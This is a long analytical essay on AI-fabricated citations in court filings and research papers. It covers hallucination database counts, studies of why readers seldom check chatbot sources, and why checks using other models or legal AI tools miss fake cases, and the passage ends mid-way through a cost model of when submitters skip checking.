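The standard count of AI hallucinations in court filings comes from a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started in April 2025. It had 116 cases a month later (Willison, 2025) and 1,455 by May 17, 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 cases as of November 23, 2026.

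Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough, though he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use. He does not try to cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

The total is therefore not a count of invented cases. In one entry, from May 2026, a federal court in Michigan warned a lawyer about a single false quotation. In another, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer for filing a "fable" he had written with ChatGPT. Many courts issued only a warning, without a punishment.

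The legal data company Vaquill downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, when it had 2,184 entries. Of these, 1,492 were from the United States. Pro se litigants, people who appear in court without a lawyer, accounted for 885 of the American entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The entries for American lawyers grew quickly:

| Year of decision | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
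| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to October 12 | 361 |

British cases lean further towards people without lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of his 100 entries to them and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. He warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors. That comparison would require knowing how many filings each group made with AI, and judges may also read a layperson's citations with more suspicion.

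A Canadian count is useful because Canadian cases are easy to look up on CanLII, which is free and nearly complete. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found 111 decisions that had flagged fictitious citations by March 2026. Canada has about an eighth of the population of the United States, so this is equivalent to around 900 American decisions, which is probably close to the number of American decisions in Charlotin's database from the same period. The two lists use different rules, so the comparison is rough. But it gives no sign that CanLII has kept fabricated cases out of Canadian courts, so the price of Westlaw can't be the main reason people don't check.

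### The fall during 2026

The number of cases recorded worldwide has started to fall. According to Robert, Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes this largely to better models and tools.

Part of the fall may be due to delays in finding decisions. The database had 1,522 entries at the end of May. Judging by the November figures, courts had issued about 1,700 relevant decisions by then, assuming an even pace through the second quarter, so about a tenth were still missing from the database. Adding a tenth to the third-quarter count would bring it to about 414, still below the first quarter's, so the decline is probably real but smaller than it looks.

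Better models are a plausible cause, but lawyers may also be checking more after three years of embarrassing stories, or judges may have stopped remarking on a problem that no longer surprises them. That last change would lower the count even if the number of fabricated citations stayed the same.

### Solo lawyers and small firms

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied which lawyers get caught, using 114 American cases from the database decided between June 2023 and October 2025. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices, of which 90% were solo practices (65) or firms with 2 to 25 lawyers (51). Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

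It is tempting to conclude that small firms check less. But the 90% means little without knowing how many litigating lawyers work in such firms. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices but gives no percentage. If the share is *s*, lawyers in small firms turn up in her sample more often than other lawyers by a factor of about

9(1 − *s*)/*s*.

If 90% of litigators work in small firms, the factor is one and there is no difference to explain. If 75% do, the factor is three, and if 50% do, it is nine. The comparison also has to count lawyers rather than firms, because a thousand solo lawyers count as a thousand firms, while K&L Gates counts as one firm with more than a thousand lawyers.

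Even a factor of three could have other causes. Lawyers in small firms may file more briefs each, or use ChatGPT where a large firm would pay for a legal database. Small plaintiffs' firms often face well-funded defence lawyers, who have the time and the subscriptions to look up every cited case. Large firms may also find and correct more of their errors before a judge writes about them.

The evidence from research is better because it includes papers without fabrications. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found substantially higher rates in papers with one or a few authors than in those with larger teams. The last authors on affected arXiv papers also had 62% fewer earlier publications than those on similar papers without unmatched references. Both findings fit the idea that colleagues or experience help to catch fake references. But a colleague can still miss fabrications, as LoDuca did when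 he read Schwartz's brief.

### Are caught cases too rare to matter?

Charlotin thinks the problem is modest: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He has built a reference checker, so he has some interest in the problem looking large, which makes his view more persuasive. American courts take in tens of millions of new cases a year. Most never lead to a brief with legal citations, but 1,492 decisions in over three years are still a tiny share.

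The objection is right about the cases that courts have written about. It does not follow that fabrications are rare, because the count depends on several things at once. Let *F* be the number of filings, *a* the share that people draft with AI, *m* the share of those drafts in which the model fabricates something, *c* the chance that the submitter catches it, and *d* the chance that someone later notices it and the decision ends up in the database. Then the number of entries is

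*F* × *a* × *m* × (1 − *c*) × *d*.

Suppose people draft 30% of a million filings with AI, and a tenth of those drafts contain a fabrication. If submitters catch 95% of the fabrications and courts expose half of the rest, there will be 750 entries. If submitters catch only half and courts expose 5% of the rest, there will also be 750 entries. But 750 fabrications go unnoticed in the first case and 14,250 in the second.

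The database lacks the information needed to distinguish these two situations. Someone would have to check a random sample of briefs, as auditors have done with references in papers. Until then, the low count is fairly weak evidence that judges rarely read fabricated cases without knowing it.

### AI use, detection and failure to check

The growth of the database is ambiguous in the same way. Entries for American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, a fifteenfold increase. More lawyers certainly use AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But AI use cannot have grown fifteenfold in a year if it was already common. More likely, opponents and judges also began to look for fake cases, and courts began to write about them. Charlotin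 only started collecting decisions in 2025, so he had to go back and find the earlier ones.

It is often unclear whether AI was responsible. Vaquill's count lists the AI tool as "Implied" in 321 of the 587 entries for American lawyers and "Unidentified" in another 145. A chatbot is by far the most likely source of an invented case with a full citation, but it is quite possible for a wrong quotation to be an ordinary mistake.

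Detection is less of a problem for papers, because an auditor applies the same test to every year. But the rate of fabricated references in published papers still depends on both how much authors use AI and how well they check its output. In Naser's test, the best model fabricated about 11.4% of its references when it worked without search. Authors could produce arXiv's rate of 0.39% by taking 3.4% of their references from such a model and checking none of them. They could also produce it by taking 34% of their references from the model and removing nine-tenths of the fabrications.

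Each fabricated reference in a published paper got past whatever checks the author, reviewers and editor made. The audits therefore show that failures to check affect one or two papers in a hundred at some leading computer science conferences. They cannot measure how often people check, because a fabricated reference that an author looked up and deleted doesn't appear in the published paper.

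## Why readers do not suspect a fabricated item

Unlike auditors of published work, experimenters can measure how often people check, because they know which answers are wrong and can record which links people open. In two recent experiments, people looked at few of the sources a chatbot gave them. In another, they were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. People mostly look things up when they have doubts, and a fabricated reference usually looks too ordinary to raise any.

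### Suspicion, verification and reliance

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish three things that studies of AI advice often treat as one. *Suspicion*, which they call skepticism, means recognising that an answer may be wrong and needs checking. *Verification* means checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. *Reliance* means letting the answer affect a decision.

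Suspicion, verification and rejection can each occur without the others. A hurried author may suspect a reference and cite it anyway, and an editor may reject a sloppy paper without looking up any of its references. Schwartz searched for *Varghese* with very little suspicion, so he took the empty result to mean that the case was hard to access. A lack of suspicion can therefore keep people from checking, and can lead those who do check to explain away what they find.

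Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of people using AI advice. All 18 cover reliance, six cover verification, and only two cover suspicion. In those two, the researchers inferred suspicion from behaviour, such as how often people disagreed with the AI. Without a direct measure, it is hard to tell whether someone who accepted a wrong answer never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked badly. A warning might help someone who had no doubts, but someone who couldn't check their doubts without a Westlaw subscription needs a cheaper legal database.

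The review also describes two reasons a reader may become suspicious. The answer may seem implausible, contradict itself or conflict with what the reader knows, or the reader may know that a certain kind of content, such as a citation or a number, is often wrong. The second reason matters more for fabricated references because they rarely look odd. *Varghese*, for example, had a plausible airline, a real court and a page number in the right range.

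### The habit of assuming that others tell the truth

In cooperative conversation, people seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to, a habit known as the "truth default" (Clare and Levine, 2019, cited by Blanchard and colleagues). The habit is sensible, because most statements are honest and nobody has time to check them all. It was especially safe for references before chatbots, because anyone who wanted a fake case had to invent the parties, the court and the judge, and risked their career by doing so. A chatbot can produce one in seconds for a user who doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

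Scholars trust each other's reference lists in the same way. According to *sciwrite-lint* (2026), Simkin and Roychowdhury traced misprints from paper to paper and estimated in 2003 that authors had copied 70% to 90% of citations without reading the cited work.

The most direct evidence on whether professionals suspect fabricated references is a small survey by Xu and colleagues. Of 30 peer reviewers, 80% had never suspected a fake reference in a paper they reviewed, and 77% did not check references thoroughly. Of 94 authors, 41.5% copied reference entries in BibTeX, a standard file format, without checking them.

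Even alert reviewers might give the answer that 80% gave. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 1.61% of the 2025 papers had an invalid citation. At that rate, a reviewer who has read 20 papers has a 72% chance of never having seen one with an invalid citation. But submitted papers may contain more fake citations than accepted ones, and a careful reviewer should also have had a few false alarms over real references that looked odd. So the 80% probably reflects some lack of suspicion, though less than it seems to.

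### Fluent text and correct formatting

Readers have long used clumsy sentences and broken formatting as signs of careless work. Those signs don't help them catch a language model's errors, because the model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong.

A feature of a reference is informative only if real and fabricated references differ in how often they have it. If a share *q* of fabricated references and a share *r* of real ones have the feature, seeing it multiplies the odds that the reference is fabricated by *q*/*r*. For correct formatting, both shares are close to one, so seeing it barely changes the odds. Other features can mislead readers. Rao and colleagues describe early research in which fabricated references always named real journals, and 18% of them carried a link, compared with 5% of real ones. In that sample, a link multiplied the odds of fabrication by 3.6, although many readers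 would have found it reassuring.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how people judge an answer when it comes with a fluent explanation. They asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, and another could open the three most relevant paragraphs. Another group got an explanation from a language model that the researchers had prompted to justify the answer.

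| Material | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. If 30% of answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is (0.3 + accuracy − acceptance)/0.6. The groups barely differed in overall accuracy, because people who accept nearly everything are right whenever the answer is correct. But those who read the explanation missed more than half of the errors, and they were just as confident as the others.

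This is only partly a test of fluency, because the explanation also argued for the answer, and the instructions said the explanation came from a different AI that had checked the answer. But a legal brief puts its reader in a similar position, since it argues that each case it cites applies. Blanchard and colleagues report another experiment, by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

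### Citations that nobody opens

Sources can only expose an error if someone looks at them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Some saw answers with no citations, some with one and some with five. Each citation was a number in brackets that revealed a web address when hovered over. Some participants got addresses from a Google search on the answer, while others got unrelated addresses taken from earlier participants' questions.

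People gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations, and five citations did no better than one. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. This advantage seems to disappear when people check the random citations. Answers whose random citations had been checked averaged 7.55 out of 10, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Some people who checked may already have had doubts, so checking itself may not have lowered their trust.

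Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42.1%) checked at least one, but together they checked only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. At that rate, a single fabricated reference in a list has about a one in ten chance of being checked if people choose what to check at random. Even this overstates the chance, because Ding and colleagues counted hovering over the number as a check.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found similar behaviour with nine newer chatbots. They asked 12 students to judge how accurate the answers were and tracked their mouse activity. The students hovered over and clicked on fewer than 25% of references in every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. With so few students, the differences between chatbots mean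 little. Mouse tracking also can't show whether someone read a visible link and recognised the source. Still, the students rarely opened the references even though they had been asked to judge accuracy.

Readers may not suspect a fabricated item partly because they take signs of quality as proof that somebody has already checked it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels showing how confident a system was in its answer. One user took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". A row of citations could easily give the same impression.

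### Rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, they missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the images did, they missed 30%. People who seldom find anything give up sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

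*Automation complacency* is a related problem, in which people stop watching a machine that usually works. In a 1993 flight simulation study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers handled the steering and fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers noticed about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers whose only task was to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures. A reviewer trying to follow a proof or a judge weighing an argument is also busy with other work.

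Fabricated references are much rarer than the tools in the images. At the 0.14% rate İlter found, someone would have to look up about 700 references on average to find the first fake, or every reference in 14 papers with 50 references each. A conscientious reviewer could check every reference for a year, find nothing wrong and reasonably conclude that the effort was pointless.

The comparison between searching a database and scanning an image is limited, because Westlaw returns no result for a fake case however rare fake cases are. Rarity therefore mainly affects whether people search and whether they believe an empty result. It also affects some readers more than others. Judging by Naser's test, an author who checks references from a chatbot that lacks search will soon find a fake. As models improve, that author's experience will become more like the reviewer's, and suspicion may fade just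 as the remaining errors become harder to spot.

### What money and feedback change

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), tested whether people notice when a chatbot is wrong about something they could work out for themselves. In three experiments, with 359, 485 and 450 people, they set seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot on the page, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

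In the first experiment, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, they solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right but only 31.5% of those it got wrong. They consulted it about half the time, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised their confidence by about 12 points out of 100, even though half of its answers were wrong.

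In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, this raised the share of its wrong answers that they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, though they still accepted more than half. It also slightly raised the share of its correct answers that they accepted, from 87.6% to 92.2%, so they had become better at telling the two apart.

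Shaw and Nave combined the bonus with the feedback, so their result can't show which one had the effect. Later experiments used money without feedback. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose a model that got such questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

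In the first of the five experiments, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask the model. In another, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. A gain or loss of 10 cents per answer made people ask the model a little less often and raised their share of correct answers to 17%, but didn't significantly change how often they declined. In a further experiment, reminding people of the money before each question raised the share who declined with AI from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% without it.

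Following the chatbot's advice may have been sensible delegation, even though the advice was bad. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the bad advice rules this out, but the participants couldn't have known in advance that this model would nearly always be wrong, and most chatbots they had used were probably right more often than not. The jump in confidence is more worrying, because people who had just seen a question they couldn't answer no longer felt that they didn't know the answer.

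*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied whether people look things up, which was not the focus of either experiment above. It gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a web search button below it. The chatbot was wrong half the time. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary websites on every question and 63 on none. Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots in general checked much less, and people who thought a question was hard for a chatbot checked somewhat more.

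So whether people checked an answer depended mostly on the person and hardly at all on the answer. If that also holds for references, readers are no more likely to check a fake citation than the real ones around it, and whether anyone catches it depends mostly on who reads the brief.

Visiting websites did not make people more accurate either, but this result probably doesn't carry over to fabricated references, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which the web itself is confusing. One asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic right. Many sources point to Estonia in 2000, but the accepted answer was 2009. A search for *Varghese* in a complete database would show that the case isn't there. Asking the same chatbot whether its answer is right, as Schwartz did, provides much weaker evidence.

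### From online quizzes to signed documents

None of these experiments asked professionals to sign off on a reference, which is their main weakness. Most participants were students or members of the public, solving puzzles or answering general questions for small payments. Lawyers are trained to look cases up, and they risk a fine and damage to their reputation if they file an invented one, which should make them more careful than someone who stands to lose 10 cents.

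Other differences work in the opposite direction. In the experiments with planted errors, between 30% and nearly 100% of the answers tested were wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of references in most of the published literature. Irons and colleagues told people to look for errors and excluded responses from those who hadn't opened the material. Yazan and colleagues put a search button on the page. LoDuca had no such prompts when he read Schwartz's brief, and he trusted Schwartz.

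Feedback is also much slower at work. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who earned a bonus also learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief usually hears nothing, either because the citations are fine or because nobody noticed the bad ones. Each uneventful filing makes the next unchecked one seem safer. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what raises and lowers suspicion than of how often lawyers or reviewers check.

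Most evidence from professionals is self-reported. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 peer reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience. The interviewed reviewers said citations were important but gave checking them a low priority, and each chose which ones to look at. Fang and colleagues also read the reviewer guidelines of six leading conferences and found that only ICLR's encouraged reviewers to look up citations.

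Such answers may also make respondents look more careful than they are. Rao and colleagues cite a survey, apparently the one by Xu and colleagues, in which 87% of researchers said they always verify AI-generated citations, although 42% copied BibTeX entries without checking them. Both answers can be true, since an author may copy the entry from a publisher's website. But in Ding's experiment, where a computer recorded the checks, people checked one answer in ten.

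### General and targeted warnings

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with the standard notice as without it. Spearing and colleagues gave participants a stronger warning, telling them in advance that AI was an unreliable source. This lowered their general trust in AI, but specific false statements from an AI still influenced them about as much as without the warning.

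Stronger reminders can reduce reliance without improving judgement. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and on estimating numbers from images. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each made people accept fewer wrong answers in at least some conditions. But people generally got no better at deciding when to rely on the AI, and some grew more confident after deciding badly.

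A general warning applies equally to every statement, so it can't help a reader choose what to check. Suppose a chatbot writes a memo with 40 statements, including four citations, one of which is fake. A reader who checks four statements at random has a 10% chance of finding the fake, while a reader who knows to check the citations will find it by checking all four. The warning also appears beside every correct answer, so people probably learn to ignore it.

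Targeted warnings have done better so far. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them detect its errors in three fields. Blanchard and colleagues consider the approach promising but note that the evidence is limited. None of the studies they reviewed compared a risky kind of content with a safer one in the same experiment.

Warren and colleagues have since made such a comparison. They showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various confidence labels and sources. The labels and sources had small effects on ratings, and these effects vanished once people learned whether the answer was correct. But people were more sceptical of medical answers whatever the label, so some kinds of content do make people warier, at least in their ratings. The study did not test citations, which people may be less likely to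 suspect because a citation is what they normally look for when they want reassurance.

Knowing about the problem is not enough. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.3% of the 75 researchers who used AI said they encountered invented citations often or very often. American lawyers have had official guidance since 2024, but courts have continued to find invented cases. This doesn't prove that targeted warnings fail, since there might have been more invented cases without them. But lawyers can easily forget guidance they read months before filing, and a reminder next to each citation might work better.

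Such a reminder would also reach only the person using the chatbot. A notice beside *Varghese* might have stopped Schwartz. If it hadn't, he would not have copied the notice into the brief, and LoDuca would have seen an ordinary citation.

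## Checks that cannot detect the error

Some people who file fabricated items have checked them, or believe they have. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. Other lawyers have run a brief through several chatbots, trusted the AI assistant in a legal database, or found a case with a similar name and stopped there. Some of these checks took hours, but they would have produced much the same result whether or not the cases existed.

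An *independent check* uses a source that would not repeat the error the reader is looking for. A court database is independent of a chatbot because it lists decisions that courts have issued, so a case the chatbot invented would not be in it. Independence also depends on the error, since a list of case names and numbers can show that a case exists but not what the court decided.

### Asking a chatbot

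A model asked to confirm its own citation relies on the same training that produced the citation. Kalai and colleagues argue that models are better at judging statements than at writing them, so asking has some value. But a model that never learned whether an obscure case exists can judge the citation only by its plausibility, and fabricated citations are usually plausible.

Checking a model's output with a different model can also miss fabrications. Amir Mostafavi, a lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (California Court of Appeal, 2025), used ChatGPT to improve his brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* by James Mixon, a managing attorney at that court. The brief still contained 21 fabricated quotations when he filed it. Most of them cited real cases, according to the court's opinion, so he could have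 found the fabrications by opening those cases. One quotation attributed the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" to a 1989 opinion that contains neither "frivolous" nor "tactics".

Three reasonably good, independent checkers would not have missed 21 fabricated quotations. If each had caught a random half, the draft would have needed about 168 fabricated quotations for 21 to remain, but the opening brief had only 23 case quotations in total. The later models either caught very little, missed the same quotations as each other, or added new ones. Mostafavi might also have ignored their warnings, but he told the court he hadn't known that AI often invents legal sources, according to 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*.

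Steven Feldman, a lawyer in a New York trademark case, described a similar process. He testified that he put a brief through vLex, a research service with AI features, then through Paxton AI, a citation checker, and then through AI again, according to Judge Katherine Polk Failla's February 2026 decision in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. Feldman suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe him and concluded that he had used AI to generate the citations and never properly verified them. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis for free at a bar association library, but he said he "didn't have the time".

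Outside the courts, Yazan and colleagues found that participants who more often opened another chatbot or an AI search summary before answering were more accurate overall. The gain was clear when the first chatbot had been right, but there was no significant gain when it had been wrong. This is what one would expect if AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, but the evidence is weak. Participants chose for themselves whether to consult a second AI, and the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

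People without lawyers also compare models, though most don't mention checking at all. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for real legal matters. Only 17.3% reported checking the advice against another model, a legal source or a professional. Fifteen posts (9.8%), more than half of those that reported a check, described comparing models, and one user made the models "argue with each other". Other people may have checked without mentioning it.

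In 30 of the posts (19.6%), people asked other Reddit users to assess the advice before they acted on it. That can be an independent check if someone looks up the law, but most of the attention came from technology forums. Posts there drew an average of 38.4 comments, of which only 11% discussed the substance. Posts in legal forums drew an average of only 2.5 comments, though 66% of those discussed the substance.

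### When agreement between models is evidence

Agreement is useful only if the second model is less likely to approve a fabricated citation than a real one. Its overall accuracy doesn't settle this. Suppose one model produces 1,000 citations, of which 100 are fabricated, and a second model judges each one real or fake. In both rows of this table, the second model is right 900 times out of 1,000:

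| Second model's errors | Real citations approved (of 900) | Fabricated citations approved (of 100) | Fabricated share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first model's | 810 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Mostly shared with the first model | 880 | 80 | 8.3% |

The second model's approval reduces the chance that a citation is fake from 10% to 1.2% if the two models' errors are independent, but only to 8.3% if they share errors, in which case the user has learned almost nothing. A third model with the same blind spots would approve the same 80 fake citations and make the user more confident in them.

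Models are likely to share errors because their developers train them on much of the same public text. If one model never learned a case, another often didn't either, and both then have to judge by plausibility. They can also repeat the same mistake if many websites make it.

The way the user asks also matters. "Is this case real?" has two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong must agree. "Which case decided this, and where can I find it?" has many wrong answers, so if two models separately give the same parties, court, volume and page, they probably learned them from text about a real case. The three titles that models gave for Kalai's dissertation all differed, so at least two were wrong. Asking another model whether one of those titles was correct might not have revealed an error.

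If two models give the same details about a court case, the case probably exists, but both may still give the same wrong account of what the court decided. Looking up the case takes about as long as asking a second model.

### AI tools inside legal databases

Lawyers have more reason to trust an AI tool sold by a legal publisher, and some have blamed such tools for their false citations. In one case, the lawyer's explanation did not hold up.

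In June 2025 Laci Hamilton asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana to transfer her client's lawsuit, and the defendants called three of her citations "suspicious". According to the court's decision in *Nora v. M & A Transport, Inc.* (2025), Hamilton said she had "mistakenly verified" them with Westlaw Precision, which she described as an AI-assisted tool, instead of Westlaw's ordinary database. The judge asked for her research history, which did not contain the citations. Hamilton then said that another lawyer at her firm had emailed them to her. Under oath, she said she had "assumed" they came from Westlaw because she did all her research there, and agreed that Westlaw had not generated them.

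The judge fined Hamilton $1,000, partly for misstating where the citations came from. 404 Media's list still describes her as a lawyer who "blames Westlaw" and omits the retraction. The case is therefore not evidence that Westlaw's AI invented anything, or that she had checked the citations with it.

A search of Westlaw's ordinary database would have quickly exposed two of the three citations. *Mader v. Advanced Neuromodulation Systems* did not exist, and its Westlaw number belonged to a New Jersey disciplinary case. *Gallagher v. Wilton Enterprises* was the name of a real case, but the volume and page belonged to another. The third, *Krapf v. St. Luke's Hospital*, was real and correctly cited but had nothing to do with transferring lawsuits, so Hamilton would have had to read it to catch the error.

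Specialist tools can still produce false authorities. In the Institute for Justice's *Short Circuit 313 Transcript* (2024), a speaker from vLex explains the usual method, *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software searches for documents relevant to the question, then gives them to a language model with the question and an instruction to answer only from those documents.

Every case in the database may be real, but the model still writes the answer. If the search returns cases on a slightly different point, the model may stretch them to fit or fill the gap from its training. It may put its own paraphrase in quotation marks, or attribute one court's ruling to another. The instruction makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

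Sometimes the database contains a fake. After Castel attached a copy of *Varghese* to his opinion, Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text, with links to other fake cases, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Both replaced the text with an image within a few days. Before then, a search tool could have retrieved the text and passed it to a model as ordinary case law.

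In the best-known measurement of these tools, a 2025 Stanford study cited by UNC Law Library, Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers. The study counted answers as hallucinations if they misstated the law or cited a source that did not support them, so these are not rates of invented cases. The models behind the tools have changed since then, and the current rates may be quite different.

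Courts were still finding such errors in 2026. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a criminal appeal in the Sixth Circuit, the judges became suspicious because a brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform. The lawyer, Steven Howe, admitted that a staff member had uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel to create a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours.

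All the authorities in the brief were real, but three quotations were invented. The brief also said that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. Neither an existence check nor an identity check would have found anything wrong. Howe worked on the draft for six hours without opening *Washington*, which would have shown him the error in minutes. The court removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal. It warned that lawyers need to know a tool's weaknesses even when it comes from a trusted legal provider.

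404 Media's best example involving Lexis is a lawyer in Washington, DC, who used the company's AI product, Protégé, and admitted ignoring its warning and not double-checking its citations. The lawyer then edited the brief with the writing programs Grammarly and ProWritingAid, and later found added quotations and a case that did not exist. It is unclear which program was responsible, but reading the cases would have caught the errors.

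Some lawyers may not realise they are using generative AI. In a Mississippi case, a lawyer told the court that her firm used legal research software, not generative AI, according to Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Judge Penalizes Attorneys for Filing AI-Generated Fake Citations*. The judge found invented citations in both sides' briefs. Her June 2026 order, quoted in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, criticised the lawyers' "practice of blindly relying on technology". Legal research software now often includes a chatbot, so the distinction offers little protection.

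### Citations that look right

In July 2026 a federal judge in Michigan looked up *Taylor v. Hott*, 724 F. App'x 387, 392 (6th Cir. 2018), which a government lawyer had cited in an immigration case. The citation has everything a lawyer would expect, including the exact page of the supposed quotation. According to the UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*, the judge found an unrelated arbitration case at that location and no federal case containing the quoted words. The judge thought generative AI had probably produced the citation. The error was not visible on the page, so the government's lawyer could not have caught it by reading the citation more carefully.

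A search can also miss a fabricated citation if the searcher accepts a similar result as a match. After Failla warned Feldman about his first brief, Feldman submitted another that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, with volume and page numbers for two decisions that did not exist. One set of numbers led to a criminal appeal and the other to a dispute over the rules for pet stores. Feldman defended the citation with a screenshot of a Google Scholar search for "himmelstein consumer". The third result was a real case with almost the same name, and he argued that this proved the citation existed.

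The real case had a different volume, page and year, and it concerned credit reporting, not the New York consumer law he was writing about. The case he had meant to cite was the first result on the same screen. Comparing the details would have shown him the mismatch in a minute. Failla eventually entered judgment against his client because of his repeated false citations.

A working link can also mislead. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case's name to the real case at the same volume and page. The reader has to compare the names after clicking, as with a chimeric reference whose DOI works.

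### How to test a check

A usable check has to give a different result for a fabricated item than for a real one. A user can test a tool for this before relying on it by taking ten real citations, making ten fake ones by changing the parties and page numbers, confirming in a court database that the fakes match nothing, and running all twenty through the tool. If the tool approves eight of the fakes, its approval means very little. *Varghese* is a poor choice for this test because newer chatbots may have been trained on news reports that it is fake.

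The test should also include items the tool may not cover. Feldman complained that his tools "do not verify Westlaw citations and did not flag the inaccuracies". If a tool skips a citation without flagging it, the user may think the citation has passed. The tool needs to show which citations it found, which it searched for and did not find, and which it could not check.

A chatbot with web search can be part of a good check if it links to the decision and the user opens the link, compares the names and numbers, and reads the relevant passage. The user then relies on the court's text, and the chatbot has only helped find it.

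## When skipping the check pays

A lawyer may know that chatbots invent cases, have a court database open, and still file a brief without looking up the cases it cites. The check takes time now and usually finds nothing, while the penalty it might prevent is uncertain and months away. Skipping it can therefore be in the signer's interest even when it is bad for everyone else.

### The submitter's choice

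Suppose that checking a document costs *c* and finds any fabricated item in it. Let *q* be the chance that the document contains one, *d* the chance that someone catches it after filing, and *L* the submitter's loss if that happens. A submitter who doesn't check can expect to lose *q* × *d* × *L* on average, so checking pays when

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

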